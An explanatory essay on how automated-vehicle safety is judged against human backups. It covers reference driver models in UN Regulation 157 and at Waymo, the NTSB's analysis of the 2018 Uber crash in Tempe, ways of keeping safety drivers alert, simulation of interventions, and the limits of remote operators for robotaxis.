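Regulators of automated cars use assumed human responses to set a pass mark for the automation, not to estimate p for real drivers. A reference driver model simulates a driver in the same emergency as the automated car, and the car should avoid any crash that the simulated driver would have avoided.

UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, includes guidance with a model of a "competent and careful" driver. For a car that cuts in from the next lane, its main parameters are:

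| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car's movement becomes a possible danger | 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking on a dry road | 0.774 g |

If an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and another car cuts in at 60 km/h, the gap between them closes at 11.1 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 12.8 metres before the model driver brakes, 6.2 metres while the braking builds up and 5.1 metres under full braking until the speeds match. The model driver avoids a crash if the gap was more than about 24 metres when the danger first appeared.

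If the automated car crashed with a gap of 30 metres, it failed the test because the model driver would have avoided the crash. But a model driver who took 0.6 seconds longer to react would have needed almost 31 metres and crashed too, so the same car would pass. Assuming a slower human response therefore makes the test easier when the automation is compared with a human driver, but makes approval harder when the safety case depends on a person taking over.

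Real drivers also differ from each other, even when all are attentive. Suppose their delay before braking follows a lognormal distribution, the skewed shape often used for takeover times. It averages 1.15 seconds, like the model's, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, a value invented for illustration.

| Gap when the danger appears | Reference driver | Real drivers who would crash |
|---|---|---|
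| 20 m | Crashes | 84% |
| 25 m | Avoids the crash | 36% |
| 30 m | Avoids the crash | 10% |
| 40 m | Avoids the crash | 0.5% |

The fixed model sets the cutoff between avoidable and unavoidable crashes at 24 metres, although about a third of these attentive drivers would still crash at 25 metres. That cutoff may be reasonable as a pass mark for a machine, since society can demand more of a machine than of an average driver. But it would be a serious error to use the same yes-or-no result to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have.

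The regulation now allows a second driver model, which starts to brake gently when a situation is becoming unsafe, before there is an emergency. It can therefore avoid some crashes that a purely reactive driver would not, so a manufacturer's result may depend on which model it uses.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its cars with NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model's reaction time varies between events, because a driver can recognise a sudden cut-in almost at once but may take longer to realise that a car ahead is slowly drifting across the line. The model times the response from the point where events begin to contradict what the driver expected, and allows more time when the evidence builds up slowly. Waymo fitted it to recordings of people in real crashes and near-crashes.

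In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of fatal crashes from Arizona. In each simulation, either its software or the reference driver replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The reference driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced that risk by 93%.

Waymo selected the cases from fatal crashes, so the people involved avoided none of them. Almost any competent software would look excellent compared with those people, so an attentive reference driver is a much more demanding benchmark. But Waymo designed both the benchmark and the car, and the comparison covers only responses to other people's mistakes.

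### Should the reference driver be fixed?

A fixed driver model gives the same result every time, so two laboratories testing the same car won't reach different verdicts just because one recruited quicker drivers. A regulator can run the model through thousands of scenarios, including ones too dangerous for volunteers, and manufacturers know the pass mark before they design the car. The model also excludes drunk and distracted drivers, whom few people would accept as the standard for a machine.

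The objection to the UN model is that its parameters may be less scientific than they look. Much of the evidence for them comes from Japanese research, and drivers elsewhere may leave different gaps or recognise a cut-in from different signs. The model also only brakes, while a person might steer, or might have slowed earlier after noticing the other car catching up with a lorry. If careful drivers often avoid emergencies by slowing early, an automated car could match the model in every emergency and still get into more of them than those drivers do.

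These are reasons to check the model against recordings of real drivers and revise it openly, but they do not outweigh the value of a known pass mark. A fixed response is much harder to justify when the person is part of the safety system. A regulator can decide how good a reference driver ought to be, but has to measure how well a pilot or a fallback driver responds, including how much people vary and whether they do worst in the situations that carry most of the risk.

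## Can safety drivers and remote operators keep road tests safe?

A company that tests unfinished driving software on public roads relies on a safety driver to stop the software's mistakes from hurting people. The job is much the same as that of a driver using a level 2 system. Both watch for hours with nothing else to do, and often get no alarm when the software makes a mistake.

Safety drivers are trained and supervised, and they have good reason to expect failures. But training may not prevent monitoring errors, since experienced pilots make the same ones as students in laboratory experiments. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), which proposes a way to monitor safety drivers, lists fatigue from passive watching, distraction, over-reliance and long driving times as the main causes of poor alertness.

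### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving software, with one safety driver on board. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

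| Time before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
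| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it couldn't infer that she was crossing. It also didn't treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, although Uber's safety drivers routinely met people doing this.

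Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies largely to the safety driver. When a collision seemed to require hard braking, the software waited one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It gave no alert at the start of that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the car only slowed gradually.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

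The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. But she could still respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or hit her more slowly. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This figure is cautious, because the car needed about 70 feet to stop at 44 mph, so a driver could have started braking up to 2.7 seconds after the bend. When the safety driver looked up, the car was about 60 feet from the woman.

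Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it test more cars. Uber banned drivers from using phones and filmed them with a camera in the car, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance in late 2017.

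The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against drivers' complacency. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

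The driver was clearly responsible for deliberately breaking the rules by watching a show at the wheel, but a company still has to include deliberate breaches in p, the operator's failure rate. Uber already knew that some drivers used their phones. Its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times without hitting a pedestrian, so a driver had little experience to suggest that looking away was dangerous.

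### Keeping safety drivers alert

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with different rules.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Attention monitoring | Occasional video checks | Chime and report to a supervisor after several seconds looking away |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
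| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Top speed during testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Emergency braking and lower speeds are especially valuable because they help even when the safety driver isn't paying attention. Uber made all the changes together, so its later record can't show how much each one contributed.

Waymo found that putting two people in the car was not enough to guard against fatigue. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues explain in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that the second person sits beside the driver and cannot see the driver's face clearly. Colleagues may be reluctant to report each other or admit to being tired. Some drivers also assumed that they were fine unless their partner said otherwise. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment, pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone.

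Favaro and colleagues also give figures for Google's early trial, in which employees from outside the project supervised the cars. Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of those longer than 30. The extra time in longer sessions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the risk per minute were constant and the short sessions averaged ten minutes, the long ones would have to average about an hour and a half to account for the difference. The employees had only two hours of training, so the percentages don't apply to professional safety drivers, but they support limits on continuous supervision.

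Waymo's framework combines breaks with several kinds of monitoring. A camera system checks for long eye closures and other signs of fatigue or distraction, and trained remote staff watch video of the driver and rate drowsiness. Drivers also rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and those who score six or more are advised to take an extra break. Employers are not supposed to use these scores to judge performance, since that would encourage drivers to overstate their alertness.

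When a driver has had little to do for a while, the car may also ask a question about driving conditions, which the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't answer, support staff may call. These tasks improve alertness only briefly, so the car has to repeat them. Answering a question is also easier than noticing that the car has misjudged a cyclist, so a driver who answers may still miss that kind of error.

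Training can include staged hazards. Uber's trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which crossed outside crosswalks. Such exercises teach people to recognise a hazard and respond quickly. But trainees expect hazards on a training course, so their performance there is weak evidence of whether they will still be watching after 70 uneventful laps of a public route. To measure that, a company could inject harmless faults during ordinary shifts, such as a false message that a sensor has failed, and record how many drivers notice.

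Safety drivers may need more support as the software improves. Favaro and colleagues note that some industry guidance allows less specialised training for people who test late-stage prototypes. They warn against reducing training on fatigue and complacency, because drivers have less to do as the prototype improves.

Response times reported to regulators can't show how often safety drivers fail. California once required companies to report how long their drivers took to resume manual control, and *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) analyses the reports from 2015 to 2017. Some companies gave only an upper limit, such as "less than one second". The reports also leave out cases where the driver never noticed a problem, because a response time can be recorded only when the driver takes over.

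### Why distance per intervention does not measure safety

A safety driver who intervenes early prevents engineers from seeing whether the car would have recovered on its own. Waiting gives the engineers more information but leaves less time to prevent a crash. At 45 mph, each second of waiting brings the car 66 feet closer to the hazard. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. That rule reduced unnecessary interventions but left little room for human error.

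The number of interventions therefore depends on the safety driver as well as the software. Suppose that two companies each test for 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 100 | 20 |
| Miles per intervention | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Interventions that prevented a crash | 2 | 9 |
| Crashes despite the safety driver | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per crash without a safety driver | 50,000 | 10,000 |

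Company B's cars go five times as far between interventions as Company A's, but without a safety driver they would crash five times as often. Company A's drivers may intervene more because they are more cautious, or because its routes have more situations that look dangerous but are harmless. If a safety driver watched television and never intervened, the car would have a perfect intervention record until its first crash.

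### Replaying an intervention in simulation

Engineers can find out which interventions mattered by simulating what the car would have done without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a safety driver.

The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the safety driver took over. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software and calculate the path the car would have taken. They then check whether this path overlaps the recorded path of any other road user. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would try to avoid a collision. If the two still collide, the engineers estimate how severe the impact would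 have been.

More than 99.9% of the interventions led to no simulated contact. The table shows the contacts that occurred on the road or in simulation.

| Type of contact | On the road | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Counting only the contacts on the road would have given a misleading picture of the software. It would have suggested that the main danger was other drivers running into the back of the car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. The simulations suggest that safety drivers also prevented nearly all the angled collisions and sideswipes. (Two of the 29 simulated contacts did happen on the road, but Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated because they would have been worse without the intervention.)

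These results also show that the number of interventions is a poor measure of safety, since most interventions had nothing to do with it. If fewer than 0.1% of interventions would have led to contact, there must have been more than 27,000, or at least one every 230 miles or so. Actual and simulated contacts together occurred about once every 130,000 miles.

The method depends heavily on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In one example, the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The car behind never had to brake, so replaying its recorded path in a simulation where the software keeps slowing would produce a false collision. The model has to estimate how quickly the driver behind would have responded. In another example, a car was driving the wrong way down the road at night. Waymo assumed that the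 other driver was impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so the simulation ended in a head-on collision at 29 mph.

For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that always give the same response to the same situation. Such models could miss some crashes. Suppose that in each of 100 interventions, 5% of real drivers behind the car would have braked too late. A model of a typical driver would predict no collisions, but the expected number is five. Running each case many times with different response times would avoid this problem, but would require good data on the slowest drivers.

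Driving without a safety driver would be the best check on the simulations. Waymo's cars covered 65,000 miles without one and had one contact, in which another car hit a Waymo car from behind. At the combined rate for all the driving, about half a contact would be expected over that distance. The result is consistent with the simulations, but 65,000 miles is far too few to confirm them.

### Who backs up a robotaxi?

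When a company starts carrying paying passengers, it may move the safety driver out of the driver's seat. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who can stop the car but can't steer it. Stopping would have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash, but it doesn't help when the car needs to move out of another vehicle's way, and a car that stops in moving traffic creates a new hazard.

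Some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported in July that US regulators were clearing the way for them, and that brake pedals might eventually be removed too. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in early September. The next day NHTSA said it was in contact with the company and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Nobody inside such a car can take over the steering, so any human backup for steering has to be remote.

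Remote staff can either drive the car or advise its software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo's software made every driving decision and that its remote assistants could not control the car. A remote driver's mistakes can cause a crash directly, while a remote assistant is more likely to cause harm by giving a wrong answer that the software acts on. Tests of remote assistance should therefore include misleading camera views and ambiguous questions.

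Tesla's crash reports show that remote driving has its own risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four new reports to NHTSA, one formally classified as a remote operator collision. In November, a newsletter critical of Tesla counted five remote interventions in the latest reports. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have reached level 4.

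Whether remote intervention is compatible with level 4 automation depends on why the operator stepped in. A level 4 car may get remote help after it has stopped safely, but it must not need a person to prevent a crash. Crash reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the people who intervene.

### Delay, awareness and the number of cars

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. If video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and commands take 0.1 seconds to return, a car going 30 mph travels 13 feet during the combined delay. This delay is short compared with the two or three seconds that people often need to take over, but it also affects every later correction, which makes smooth steering harder. If the connection fails, the car has to stop by itself.

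Remote operators also have to understand a situation they have just joined. They cannot feel the car brake or look out of a side window, and they may have been handling a different car moments before. In the Tempe crash, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A remote operator alerted at that moment could have done almost nothing, even with a perfect connection. Remote driving is therefore better suited to moving a stopped car than to preventing a sudden collision.

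The number of cars that one remote operator can support depends on how often the cars need help, how long each request takes and how long a car can safely wait. The table shows how often a car would have to wait because every operator was busy. It assumes that requests come at random and that, on average, each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes one minute.

| Cars per operator | Each operator has their own cars | Four operators share all the cars |
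|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 33% | 5% |

Sharing cars among remote operators greatly reduces waiting, but only if the cars' requests are independent. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo said that a spike in confirmation requests delayed some replies and that the delays contributed to congestion. A company that sets its staffing by the average number of requests may therefore have too few operators when requests surge. Tests should include many simultaneous requests and measure wrong answers as well as waiting times.

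Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, after reports that they were still doing it. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 robotaxis, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). If a car doesn't detect that it has to stop, it may never request advice, and then even an alert remote assistant responsible for no other cars couldn't correct it. If it does request advice and gets a wrong answer, the assistant's training or display needs fixing. Investigators would need the record of requests and replies for each incident to tell which happened.
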